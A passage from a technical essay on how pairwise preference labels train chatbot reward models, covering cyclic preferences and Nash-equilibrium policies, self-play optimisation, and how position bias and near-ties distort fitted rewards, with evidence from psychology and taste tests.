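the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. Because the game is symmetrical, such a policy wins at least half the time against any rival. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and voting theorists know the same solution as a maximal lottery.

In the pure cycle, the Nash policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. A chatbot that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave C. In Xing's example, the Nash policy always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other two, whereas maximising the Bradley-Terry reward selects B.

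An uneven cycle shows the difference more clearly. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 80%. With equal sampling, C has the most wins, so a reward model ranks it first. But a chatbot that always gives C loses 60% of its comparisons with one that always gives B. The Nash policy gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. Against this mixture, a rival wins half the time whichever answer it gives.

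Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the Nash policy mixes answers if and only if no single answer has a majority over every other. Any such mixture contains at least three answers. They see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a chatbot trained only to maximise a reward tends towards one answer. For three labellers, they find that the chance that one answer has a majority over every other falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. Like their theorem on cycles, this result applies to a fixed panel of labellers. For the whole population in their Luce model, the Nash policy would give only the answer with the greatest weight.

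Mixing is also less attractive when users want a consistent answer. In the uneven cycle, one user in five would get A, which has the fewest total wins, because including A protects the chatbot against a rival that favours B.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, as they do when maximising a reward. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the game to diffusion models, writes the objective as the first player's win rate, minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy (the original model), plus τ times the second player's. The first player tries to maximise this quantity and the second tries to minimise it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty guarantees a single solution. The penalty also makes the finished chatbot only approximately unbeatable, because it gives up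 some wins to stay close to the original.

Self-play methods are used to find the equilibrium in rounds. In each round of self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the current chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training raises the probability of the winners. Zhang and colleagues' variant, general preference optimisation (GPO), averages log-odds instead of win rates.

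Each round of self-play resembles a Borda count, since it ranks an answer by its average result against a set of rivals, but the set changes between rounds. When a chatbot mostly answers A, C does well, but as C becomes more common, B starts to win. The policy may therefore keep cycling. The guarantee for GPO applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, which approaches equilibrium at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds. A chatbot company would normally release the last policy, and methods such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) are designed to make that policy converge too.

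### The measured gains

Zhang and colleagues first tested their general preference model on artificial cycles, such as honest over truthful, truthful over helpful, and helpful over honest. They built four datasets of these cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers graded by AI. The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model of the same size predicted between 50% and 63% correctly.

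The researchers compare the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but a ceiling of 67% is the better reference, because any ranking of three options can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The experiment confirms that the general model can learn cycles added to the data, but it does not measure whether people's preferences contain them.

On RewardBench, a standard test in which a model has to identify the better of two answers, the general model also did better:

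| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model, two numbers per answer | General preference model, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

The advantage is large for the smaller model and slight for the larger one. The last column somewhat overstates it, because the researchers used the same test scores to choose the best number of dimensions. More importantly, these gains are not evidence of cycles, because when a test has only two answers per prompt, one score per answer is enough to get every question right. The general model may have been easier to train well, or its extra numbers may have helped it apply what it learned to new prompts.

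Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with both kinds of model and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a chatbot's answers against its own. After three rounds of GPO, the general model raised the win rate from 44.2% to 48.3% with the smaller preference model, and from 38.6% to 41.5% with the larger one. With SPPO, the gains were 3.5 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively.

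Longer answers probably account for much of this. In the final GPO round with the larger preference model, the average answer grew from 1,969 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to 3,249. On AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate, the general model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons. A language model judged all of them, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the new chatbots.

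### Is one score good enough?

Human votes provide a more direct test of whether cycles are worth modelling. Bakshi and colleagues tried flexible models on held-out Arena votes, including a general preference model with four numbers for each chatbot. These models barely improved on plain Bradley-Terry scores, and did worse than them on unfamiliar pairs. Plain scores had an average loss of about 1.05 per vote, including ties, and the flexible models reduced this by at most 0.0002. A correction with six extra parameters, based on which chatbots were related, reduced the plain scores' loss by about 0.001, mostly by predicting ties better.

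Xing estimates, after correcting for noise, that failing to model cyclic patterns increases prediction error by only about 0.0009 per decisive vote, in the units of the training loss, so even a perfect model of the cycles could not have improved the predictions by much.

These results support a reasonable case for using a single score. If preferences are nearly transitive, a more flexible model has little real structure to capture and more opportunity to fit noise. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a majority prefers the reward-maximising answer to each alternative, so Nash learning and reward maximisation select the same answer. Single scores also take less computation and let a developer rank any number of answers without contradictory results.

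The weak point in this defence is that cycles on individual prompts may cancel out in the pooled Arena votes. The decisive test for answers to a single prompt would use people's votes on all three pairs in many triples of answers, hide one pair from each triple during training, and check whether a general model predicts the hidden votes better than a Bradley-Terry model does.

Average loss may also understate the harm to the chatbot. Training pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, so a rare error at the top of the ranking matters more than an equally large error among answers the chatbot would never give. In the uneven cycle, the reward model's average loss is less than 0.1 bits above the minimum, but the answer it scores highest loses to B in 60% of comparisons.

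## Position and order effects, and how they enter the fitted reward

Pooling votes can cancel out opposite cycles, but it does not necessarily cancel out a position effect. If annotators favour whichever answer comes first, this bias influences every label they give, and the basic Bradley-Terry model has no term for it.

### Order, place and the size of a lean

Swapping two options can change the order in which a person encounters them, their location, or both. If a taster drinks two colas one after the other from the same spot, the colas differ in order but not location. Someone who looks at two photographs side by side sees them at almost the same moment, so mainly their location differs. Chatbot answers shown side by side usually differ in both, because most readers of English start on the left. A preference for the left answer could therefore be a preference for that side of the screen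 or for whichever answer they read first. Preference labels can't separate these causes unless the experimenter varies location and reading order independently.

The lean toward one position can also stay fixed or grow as the options get closer in quality. Let b be the log-odds of choosing the first of two equally good options. With a fixed lean, the log-odds of choosing A over B are A's reward minus B's, plus b if A comes first or minus b if A comes second. The table uses b = 0.5.

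| Reward gap, A minus B | A's choice rate when first | A's choice rate when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

A fixed lean therefore has its largest effect, in percentage points, on close pairs, so researchers need to compare log-odds to find out whether the lean itself grows as pairs get closer. In every row above, swapping the options changes the log-odds by 1, or twice b. If people use position only as a tie-breaker, this change will be large for near-ties and close to zero for clear differences.

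### Weights, stockings, gum and juice

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, observed that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which one they lifted first. Psychologists call this the time-order error. Researchers have since found it in hearing, vision and taste, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* (Sierra, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2022).

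Their own experiment shows that the error can depend on how close the options are. Participants judged which of two brief intervals lasted longer. One interval always lasted 120 milliseconds, and the other was 20, 60 or 100 milliseconds longer or shorter. One group always got the constant interval first and was right 84% of the time, while the other group always got it second and was right 80% of the time. Both groups tended to overestimate the first interval, so they did worse when it was the shorter one.

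In the group that was given the constant interval first, this order effect was clear only for the smallest difference, 20 milliseconds. In the second group, the log-odds of a correct answer were 1.54 higher with the longer interval first when the difference was smallest, and 1.04 higher for the middle difference. For the largest difference the effect reversed, to −0.65. A constant bias would have changed the log-odds by the same amount each time. Lengthening the pause between the intervals from 0.4 to 2 seconds also reduced the second group's average bias from 25 to 15 milliseconds. These results show that order bias can vary with how close the options are, but because the task was to judge fractions of a second, they don't establish that it does so when people read.

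In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an effect opposite to "first is best". Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and none mentioned position as a reason. People who browse from left to right reach the right-most pair last, so the result could reflect either where the pair lay or when shoppers reached it. The shoppers also chose among four options rather than the two in a pairwise comparison.

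Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, separated order from place and found an advantage for the first option, but only under some conditions. In their first experiment, 123 people saw three pairs of options (teams they might join, salesmen and saleswomen), with each option shown for 30 seconds. An implicit association test then measured how quickly they sorted names or faces when these shared a response key with words such as "best" or "worst". Participants associated the first option more readily with "better", a moderate effect (a correlation of 0.38). When the researchers asked directly which option they preferred, order made no detectable difference (p = 0.78).

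In the second experiment, people made a real choice. An experimenter approached 207 people at a Boston train station and placed two similar pieces of bubblegum on a clipboard, one after the other, varying both the order of the brands and which side the first piece went on. People told to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time, compared with 51% for those told to think about it. The 62% figure is equivalent to b = 0.49, close to the value in the table above.

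Carney and Banaji conclude that deliberate thought overrides an automatic preference for whatever comes first. The gum data support this less firmly than they appear to. Only the hurried group's preference for the first option was statistically significant, but the difference between that group's 62% and the other group's 51% could be chance. With groups of about 113 and 94 people, a gap at least that wide would occur roughly one time in ten if hurrying had no effect. In a third experiment, 31 people judged which of two convicted criminals deserved parole, and the implicit test again showed an advantage for the first option. Stated preferences also favored the first option, but not significantly.

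Taste tests can measure position effects more cleanly because the two samples can be identical. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 American and 192 Japanese participants six pairs of grapefruit juices, three of which contained the same juice twice. The study found no clear tendency to prefer the first sample. A bias as large as the hurried travellers' would have been hard to miss in 864 comparisons of identical juices. But participants could answer "no preference", which may have removed the people who would otherwise have used order to break a tie. The researchers think their procedure may explain the result, and they still recommend balancing the order because other taste tests have found position effects.

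These experiments disagree on both the direction and the size of the position effect. Carney and Banaji describe the earlier findings on adults' preferences as mixed. A developer therefore can't take a correction from the psychology literature and has to measure the position effect in their own data.

### Human judgments of text

The best-documented figures from reward-model data come from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024. For each prompt, three to five annotators usually judged the same two answers. They first rated each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal. To get one label per pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments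 and rounded the result. They dropped a tenth of the pairs because even those three judgments were far apart.

The second answer won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' preferences averaged about zero. The dataset contains roughly 9,100 pairs, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Among the pairs with a winner, the second answer won 53.3% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.13 in its favor.

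Most of the difference came from weak preferences. People rated the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points. Among stronger preferences, the second answer won only 51.6% of the time. A tie-breaking habit would produce this pattern. The researchers suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression.

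They also give a rival explanation: better models may have written more of the second answers. The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar imbalance, with the second answer rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but annotators saw both answers when they gave the ratings, so position could have affected those too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require annotators to judge the same pairs with the answers swapped.

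Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did swap the order of the answers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 15 pairs of chatbot answers to one question, once in each order, for 30 comparisons. The researchers told workers to open System A's answer first and then System B's, so position and reading order varied together.

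On average, workers chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer, in 20% of pairs. That figure counts reversals in only one direction, the more common one. Random choices picked the first position twice in 24% of pairs and the second position twice in 25%, so the workers were somewhat more consistent than chance. Whether they favored one position depends on the share of reversals in the other direction, which Koo and colleagues did not publish. If workers have a fixed lean b toward one position, the number of pairs where they pick that position twice, divided by the number where they pick the other twice, equals e to the power of 2b, however good the two answers are. If the unpublished share was also 20%, b was zero and all the reversals were noise. If it was 10%, b was 0.35. Workers may also have remembered some pairs from earlier in the session, which would make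 them look less sensitive to position.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger order effect. In the study, 369 people each read a debate between two language models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The sides took turns, and one was always right. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. In debates without the rhetorical tricks that were the study's main subject, the figures were 75% and 32%.

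Taken at face value, the overall figures imply a lean of 0.45 towards the first speaker and an advantage of only 0.08 for the truth. However, there were only four stories. The side that was right always spoke first in two of them and always spoke second in the other two. Some stories were also much harder than others: among readers who explained their decision, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72%. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would both fall in the truth-first group by chance one time in six. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) depends on counting every reader as independent evidence about order, although readers of the same story share its difficulty. The researchers would need to run each story in both orders to show how much of the lean is due to order.

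For comparison, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that language-model judges that had to pick a winner changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so the position they favoured often changed with the layout.

Human annotators probably have a small position bias in ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, if the HelpSteer2 figures are representative. The debate result suggests the bias could be much larger for long, difficult material, but this evidence is weak.

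### Random order shrinks the gaps

Suppose a developer shows A first in a random half of comparisons. The lean then helps A as often as it hurts, and it might seem to disappear. The overall choice rate is the average of the rates in the two orders. If d is the true reward gap,

P(A over B) = ½ σ(d + b) + ½ σ(d − b).

If the true reward gap is d = 1 and the lean toward the first response is b = 0.5, people choose A 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second, for an average of 72.0%. Without the lean, they would choose A 73.1% of the time. Coming first raises that rate by 9 percentage points, but coming second lowers it by 11, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. A Bradley-Terry model converts the 72.0% average into a reward gap of log(0.720/0.280), or 0.94, which is about 6% smaller than the true gap.

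The next table keeps the true gap at 1 and varies the lean.

| Lean b | Choice rate for the first of two equal answers | A when first | A when second | A overall | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for the shrinkage. Let D be the share of people who choose the first of two equally good answers minus the share who choose the second. When two answers are close in quality, the fitted gap is about 1 − D² times the true gap. For the hurried gum choices, D is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, so the factor is 0.94. For someone who picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. If the whole imbalance in the HelpSteer2 data came from position, the factor would be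 0.996, which is too close to 1 to matter.

The rule follows from the slopes of the two curves at equal quality. The average choice rate rises with d at a slope of σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), compared with ¼ when there is no lean. The ratio of the slopes is 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), which equals 1 − D² because σ(b) = (1 + D)/2.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that averaging the two orders pulls every choice rate towards 50% without crossing it, so the same answer stays ahead. They also prove that the averaged rates almost never fit Bradley-Terry scores exactly, because large gaps shrink proportionally less than small ones. With b = 0.5, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.91, while two gaps of 1 become 0.94 each and add up to 1.89. An analyst looking for cycles could therefore find small violations of the product rule that come entirely from position effects, even when the order is perfectly random.

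The evidence that this shrinkage happens in practice comes from language-model judges. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's lean on one set of questions. On another set, they estimated how sensitive its choices were to differences in quality, first without an order term and then with one. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the first sensitivity to the second followed 1 − D² closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Adding the order term raised Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

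The same mistake could affect human annotators. A company that scores its annotators by how well their labels fit the reward model might drop someone who has good judgment but strongly favors one position. That person's labels would look almost random, but an analysis that accounted for the order of the responses could still extract information about quality from them.

If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by lowering the training penalty for moving away from the original model. Multiplying all rewards by 0.94 has the same effect as raising that penalty by about 6%. Uneven shrinkage is harder to correct. Suppose annotators have no lean on simple factual questions but a lean of 2 on long legal answers, because they lose track of the first answer while reading the second. A true gap of 1 remains 1 on the factual questions but becomes 0.45 on the legal ones. The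 reward model then gives the chatbot less than half as much incentive to improve its legal answers, although people value the improvement equally. A lean that grows as the options get closer also shrinks gaps unevenly, reducing small ones much more than large ones.

### When order inflates a score

If one kind of answer always comes first, its choice rate is σ(d + b) instead of the average over both orders. The fitted gap is then d + b, so the position bias becomes part of the reward. Suppose a developer always shows the new chatbot's answer before the old one's. If the two are equally good and b is 0.5, people choose the new answer 62% of the time, and the model gives it a reward 0.5 higher. Collecting more votes in the same order won't correct this, because the expected split is still 62 to 38.

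The error is smaller when the imbalance is only partial. If the new answer comes first in three-quarters of comparisons, its choice rate is 0.75 × 62.2% + 0.25 × 37.8%, or 56%, and the fitted gap is 0.25. When the lean is small and the answers are close in quality, the lean inflates the fitted gap by about (2q − 1) × b, where q is the share of comparisons in which the new answer comes first.

A neural reward model does not take position as an input, so it can fit annotators' lean toward the first answer only through features of the text. If the new chatbot's answers usually come first and contain more headings than the old one's, headings will predict position, and the reward model can give them higher reward. Further training would then encourage the chatbot to add headings that nobody preferred. If position is unrelated to anything in the text, the lean only shrinks the gaps between fitted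 rewards.

The error can also spread to pairs whose order was balanced. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and annotators compare each pair equally often. A always comes before B, while the other two pairs appear in random order. With b = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 for A over B and zero for the other pairs. The least-squares scores from the previous section are then 0.17 for A, −0.17 for B and 0 for C. A appears better than C, and C better than B, although the votes in both comparisons were even. The rest of the position effect remains in the residuals as a cycle.

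To prevent this, the order has to be balanced within each kind of comparison, not just overall. The new chatbot could come first in 50% of all comparisons by being first on every coding prompt and second on every poetry prompt, but the reward model would then overrate its code and underrate its poems. Liu and colleagues also require balance within each judge, because a judge who strongly favours one position may otherwise see one option mostly in that position.

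### Randomising and showing both orders

Randomising the order separately for each comparison is easy and removes the inflation on average, but it leaves the shrinkage. Small samples can also come out unbalanced. In 20 comparisons of the same two answers, there is about a 12% chance that one of them comes first at least 14 times. The developer can avoid this imbalance by assigning each order to exactly half of the comparisons.

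Swapping the two answers in the finished dataset can make a pair preference model less sensitive to order, but it doesn't remove the annotators' position bias from the labels. An answer that an annotator chose because it came second is still the recorded winner after the swap.

Showing every pair in both orders balances the design exactly, but it requires twice as many judgments. It also reveals any lean toward one position directly. The table gives the four possible results when one annotator judges a pair in both orders, assuming a true gap of 1, b = 0.5 and independent judgments.

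| Result over both orders | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chooses A both times | 51% |
| Chooses B both times | 7% |
| Chooses the first position both times | 31% |
| Chooses the second position both times | 11% |

The annotator reverses on 42% of pairs, but would still reverse on 39% with no lean at all, because the two answers are fairly close. The reversal rate is therefore a poor measure of the lean. The direction of the reversals is much more useful. Half the logarithm of 31/11 is about 0.5, which recovers b. In the same way, half the logarithm of 51/7, from the top two rows, is about 1, which recovers the gap.

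The fitted gap depends on how the developer uses the two judgments. Counting both as ordinary votes gives the averaged choice rate, and the fitted gap is again 0.94. Discarding the pairs where the annotator reversed exaggerates the gap. A wins 88% of the remaining pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 2 in a Bradley-Terry model, double the true value. The lean cancels out, but requiring the same answer twice removes much of the ordinary noise that keeps reward gaps small. If a developer filters some prompts this way and not others, the two sets of rewards will be on different scales.

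Cai and colleagues point out that averaging log-odds instead of choice rates avoids the shrinkage. In the example, people choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1, is the true gap, and half their difference, 0.5, is the lean. The method requires enough votes in each order to estimate both choice rates, because with a single judgment per order, each rate is either 0% or 100% and its log-odds are infinite.

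Showing both orders to one annotator also hides part of the position bias if they remember the pair and repeat their first answer. Assigning the two orders to different annotators avoids this, but a reversal may then reflect a difference in taste rather than an effect of order.

### Adding an order term

A developer can also estimate the lean as part of the model. Cai and colleagues trace this approach to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Davidson and Beaver, who extended the Bradley-Terry model to include order effects within pairs. In its simplest form, coming first multiplies an option's odds by a constant, e to the power of b. For reward-model training, the loss for one label becomes

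−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + b × x),

where x is 1 if the chosen answer came first and −1 if it came second. Training finds b along with the other parameters. The developer then leaves b out when scoring new answers, so the reward depends only on the text.

Unlike counting votes from both orders, this method can recover the full gap of 1 in the example. Fitting the order term doesn't require every pair to appear twice, but the dataset must record which answer came first, even if the order was randomised.

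The comparisons must also make it possible to separate the lean, b, from quality. Cai and colleagues prove that if comparisons connect all the options, this is possible exactly when at least one loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. Each step around a loop adds 1 if the option being left came first in its comparison with the next one, and subtracts 1 if it came second. If A came before B, B before C, and A before C, the loop from A to B to C and back to A totals 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the data can identify b. A single pair shown in both orders is also enough, since it makes a loop of two comparisons with a total of 2.

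If every comparison puts a new answer before an old one, the developer can't tell a lean toward the first answer from higher quality in the new answers. A lean of 0.5 with equal quality predicts exactly the same votes as no lean and a quality advantage of 0.5 for the new answers. Adding an order term to the model can't fix this, so the developer has to collect at least some comparisons with the old answer first.

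Tests with language-model judges suggest that the order term is worth including when judges strongly favor one position. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the prediction loss on held-out judgments by 14% to 23% in four datasets. On one of them, MT-Bench, GPT-4 also replaced Claude v1 in first place when the term was included, in agreement with 1,689 human votes. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges on three collections of human preferences, with only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order. The judges' scores predicted human votes much worse when the model ignored order, but remained stable when it included an order term.

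Adding an order term would probably improve the fit to human judgments much less. A lean of 0.13, the most that the HelpSteer2 figures imply, adds only about 0.002 to the average loss per judgment between equally good answers. That is still roughly twice what Xing estimated for cycles in the Arena votes, and an order term needs only one extra parameter. The case for including one is stronger when the order was unbalanced, because even a small lean can then make the fitted reward favor one chatbot's style.

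A single order term also assumes that all annotators lean the same way. Suppose half lean towards the first answer by 1 and the other half lean towards the second by the same amount. The pooled votes will be the same in both orders, so the estimated b is zero, but a true reward gap of 1 still shrinks to 0.80 in the fit. Giving each annotator their own order term would fix this if each has judged enough pairs to estimate it. With only a few dozen labels per annotator, the estimates would be very noisy, and the developer would need to pull them towards the group average. If the lean also grows for close pairs, the term has to vary with the reward gap, which requires still more data.

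## Near-ties and forced choices

Even when position has no effect, an even split of votes on a pair doesn't always mean that the two answers are equally good, but the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores.

### Four reasons for an even split

At least four states of mind can lead annotators to choose each answer about half the time:

- **Indifference:** The annotator sees how the answers differ and doesn't care. One recipe lists the butter before the flour, and the other lists the flour first.
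- **No perceptible difference:** The annotator cares about the quality in which the answers differ, but the difference is too small to detect. One translation may be very slightly more faithful than the other.
- **Hard to compare:** The annotator sees the differences but has no settled way to weigh them. One reply to a grieving user is warm but vague, and the other is practical but blunt.
- **A missed difference:** One medical answer recommends ten times the correct dose. The annotator would reject it after checking, but skims both answers and picks one at random.

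Equal scores are accurate when annotators are indifferent, and they do little harm when nobody can perceive the difference between two answers. When the answers are hard to compare, equal scores hide a conflict between two standards. When annotators overlook a difference, equal scores are wrong, and training on them doesn't discourage the worse answer, such as one that recommends an overdose.

Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, separated perception from preference by paying people more for picking the longer of two lines. The closest pair measured 240 and 239 pixels, a difference of about half a millimetre, and the longer line was worth 33 cents more. Each of 113 participants judged this pair five times in forced-choice rounds. They picked the longer line 49.7% of the time because they couldn't see which one it was, even though they all had a reason to prefer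 it.

In other rounds, participants could leave the decision to a computerised coin toss. They did so in 105 of 565 judgments of the closest pair (19%), although their forced choices had been no better than a coin toss. Only one person used the coin toss all five times, and 55 never used it for this pair. People can therefore be as inconsistent in using a tie option as they are in their choices.

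The experiment also gives a rough estimate of what forcing a choice adds. Across all 12 pairs of lines, participants picked the longer line in 5,167 of 6,780 forced choices. When the coin toss was available, they picked the longer line 4,708 times and used the coin toss 842 times. If the 459 extra correct answers came from people who would otherwise have tossed the coin, those people were right about 55% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show that they could tell which line was longer.

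Researchers can find out whether people are indifferent between two options or can't tell them apart by asking something other than which they prefer. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions for taste tests: which product people prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same or different. Someone who reliably tastes a difference but has no preference is indifferent. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues tested 90 consumers on chips and fruit drinks and asked those with no preference to tell the samples apart. Some could and others couldn't, so "no preference" included both indifference and failure to detect a difference.

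Another test, slightly improving one option, can reveal when options are hard to compare. A small cut in the rent of one flat should decide the choice for someone who is indifferent between two flats, but it may not help someone torn between a garden and a short commute. Hesitation doesn't always come from a difficult trade-off, however. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found in seven studies that whether people put off choosing depended on how close the options were in attractiveness, and that the difficulty of the trade-off did not explain the results.

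Ties can also break transitivity. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, gave an example in 1956 that Duffy and Smith retell. In a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the last, a drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but have a strong preference between the first and the last. If a developer treated every "about the same" judgment as proof of equal scores, every cup would get the same score.

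### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In that model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better A would seem after careful thought, β is the attention that annotators pay to the difference, and η is any built-in tendency, such as a preference for the first answer or a familiar format. The table gives three pairs that produce identical votes.

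| Pair | True difference Δ | Attention β | Tendency η | Choice rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries of similar quality | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| An accurate summary (A) and one with a subtle false claim (B) | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 52.5% |
| A better summary (A) and one in a more familiar format (B) | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 52.5% |

The log-odds are 0.1 in every row, and we can estimate only this total from votes, so we can't use them to tell which row is correct. Training a larger reward model on the same labels doesn't solve this problem.

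Low attention also makes each label less informative, even if the researcher knows exactly how low it is and there is no built-in tendency. Suppose A and B differ in quality by 1, and the researcher wants to find out which is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's formula gives a minimum of 4 labels when β is 1 and about 325 when β is 0.1. If β is zero, the labels contain no information about quality.

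Some developers try to save money by collecting labels on the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, because in a standard Bradley-Terry model a label is most informative about the reward gap when the expected split is even. This strategy fails if the split is even because annotators didn't notice the difference.

Researchers can detect a hidden difference only by changing the conditions of the judgment, for example by giving annotators more time, the source document or a list of claims to check. If the votes then become lopsided, the annotators had been missing something. If the votes stay even, the answers may be equally good, or the difference may still be hidden. Xing proposes experiments on evaluation time, access to information and help from AI. Xing also uses a perceptual task to show that response times and eye movements can provide information that choices don't.

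### Preferences between identical products

Product researchers can create a tie by giving people the same product twice. In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers two cigarettes from the same production run and asked them to compare qualities such as flavour before stating a preference. About 40% preferred each cigarette and 20% had no preference. The results were very similar across four brands and almost 1,800 people. Asking about these qualities first may have encouraged people to look for differences that weren't there.

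Later experiments confirmed that most people state a preference, but the split was not always 40-20-40. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of identical samples. In a potato chip test with a single "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it, whether it was listed first, second or third. With two or three such options, the share rose to as much as 60%.

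The share also varies between countries. In the grapefruit juice experiment described earlier, Hasegawa and colleagues found that 24% of American and 9% of Japanese participants chose "no preference" for identical juices. Jeon and colleagues also found that Koreans chose it less often than Americans. When the sheet had two "no preference" options, this difference was significant only among people who answered anonymously. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Koreans were stating preferences to please the experimenter.

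Rating scales slightly reduce false preferences. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) found that most consumers reported preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. People stated fewer false preferences when they rated each sample separately, and fewest on a six-point scale. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of categories, which makes two ratings more likely to match.

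The wording of the task seems to matter much more. Some researchers keep only the consumers who report no preference between identical samples, which often leaves 20% to 35% of the original group. According to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, a protocol with unusual instructions and questions kept 80% to 90%. Many false preferences therefore probably arise because asking which product is better implies that one of them is. The new wording could also discourage people from reporting weak but real preferences.

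Researchers use identical pairs as a baseline for tests of different products. The method has three steps:

1. Give one group identical samples and record how many people choose each sample or "no preference".
2. Give a similar group the two real products, with the same instructions and answer sheet.
3. Check whether the second set of answers differs from the first by more than chance would explain.

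The next table applies this to two imaginary product tests, each with 200 tasters.

| Samples | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (baseline) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| New recipe (A) and old recipe (B) | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Sweet recipe (A) and salty recipe (B) | 45% | 10% | 45% |

The new recipe wins its vote, but tasters with no real preference would produce a result at least this far from the baseline 29% of the time. The sweet and salty recipes tie, but that result has only a 0.2% probability under the baseline, because so few tasters said "no preference". The tasters apparently noticed the difference but disagreed about which recipe they preferred. An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, points out that an even split alone can't show this. It could also mean that most people couldn't tell the two products apart.

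This works only if the baseline is accurate. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) show in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that an earlier version of the test gives too many false alarms unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. If only 200 people had supplied the baseline in the table, the probability for the sweet and salty recipes would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. A baseline from the wrong population is worse than one from a small sample. Japanese tasters given identical juices would appear to have strong opposing tastes if a researcher compared their responses with the American figure of 24%.

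The alternative is to discard everyone who states a preference between identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes both methods and notes that discarding these people greatly reduces the sample. The study lost fewer people when some response options were about buying the product instead of liking it.

Chatbot developers can't copy these tests exactly, because an annotator can see that two texts are identical. The nearest equivalent would be two answers that make the same points in slightly different words. The share of annotators who state a preference between them would give a rough baseline, although one wording may really be better.

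### How often chatbot answers nearly tie

The figures for chatbot answers depend heavily on what counts as a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* offered no "equal" option, so that annotators would have to choose and would look closely at small differences. The overall preference was still zero in 22% of pairs, and the researchers left these pairs out of training.

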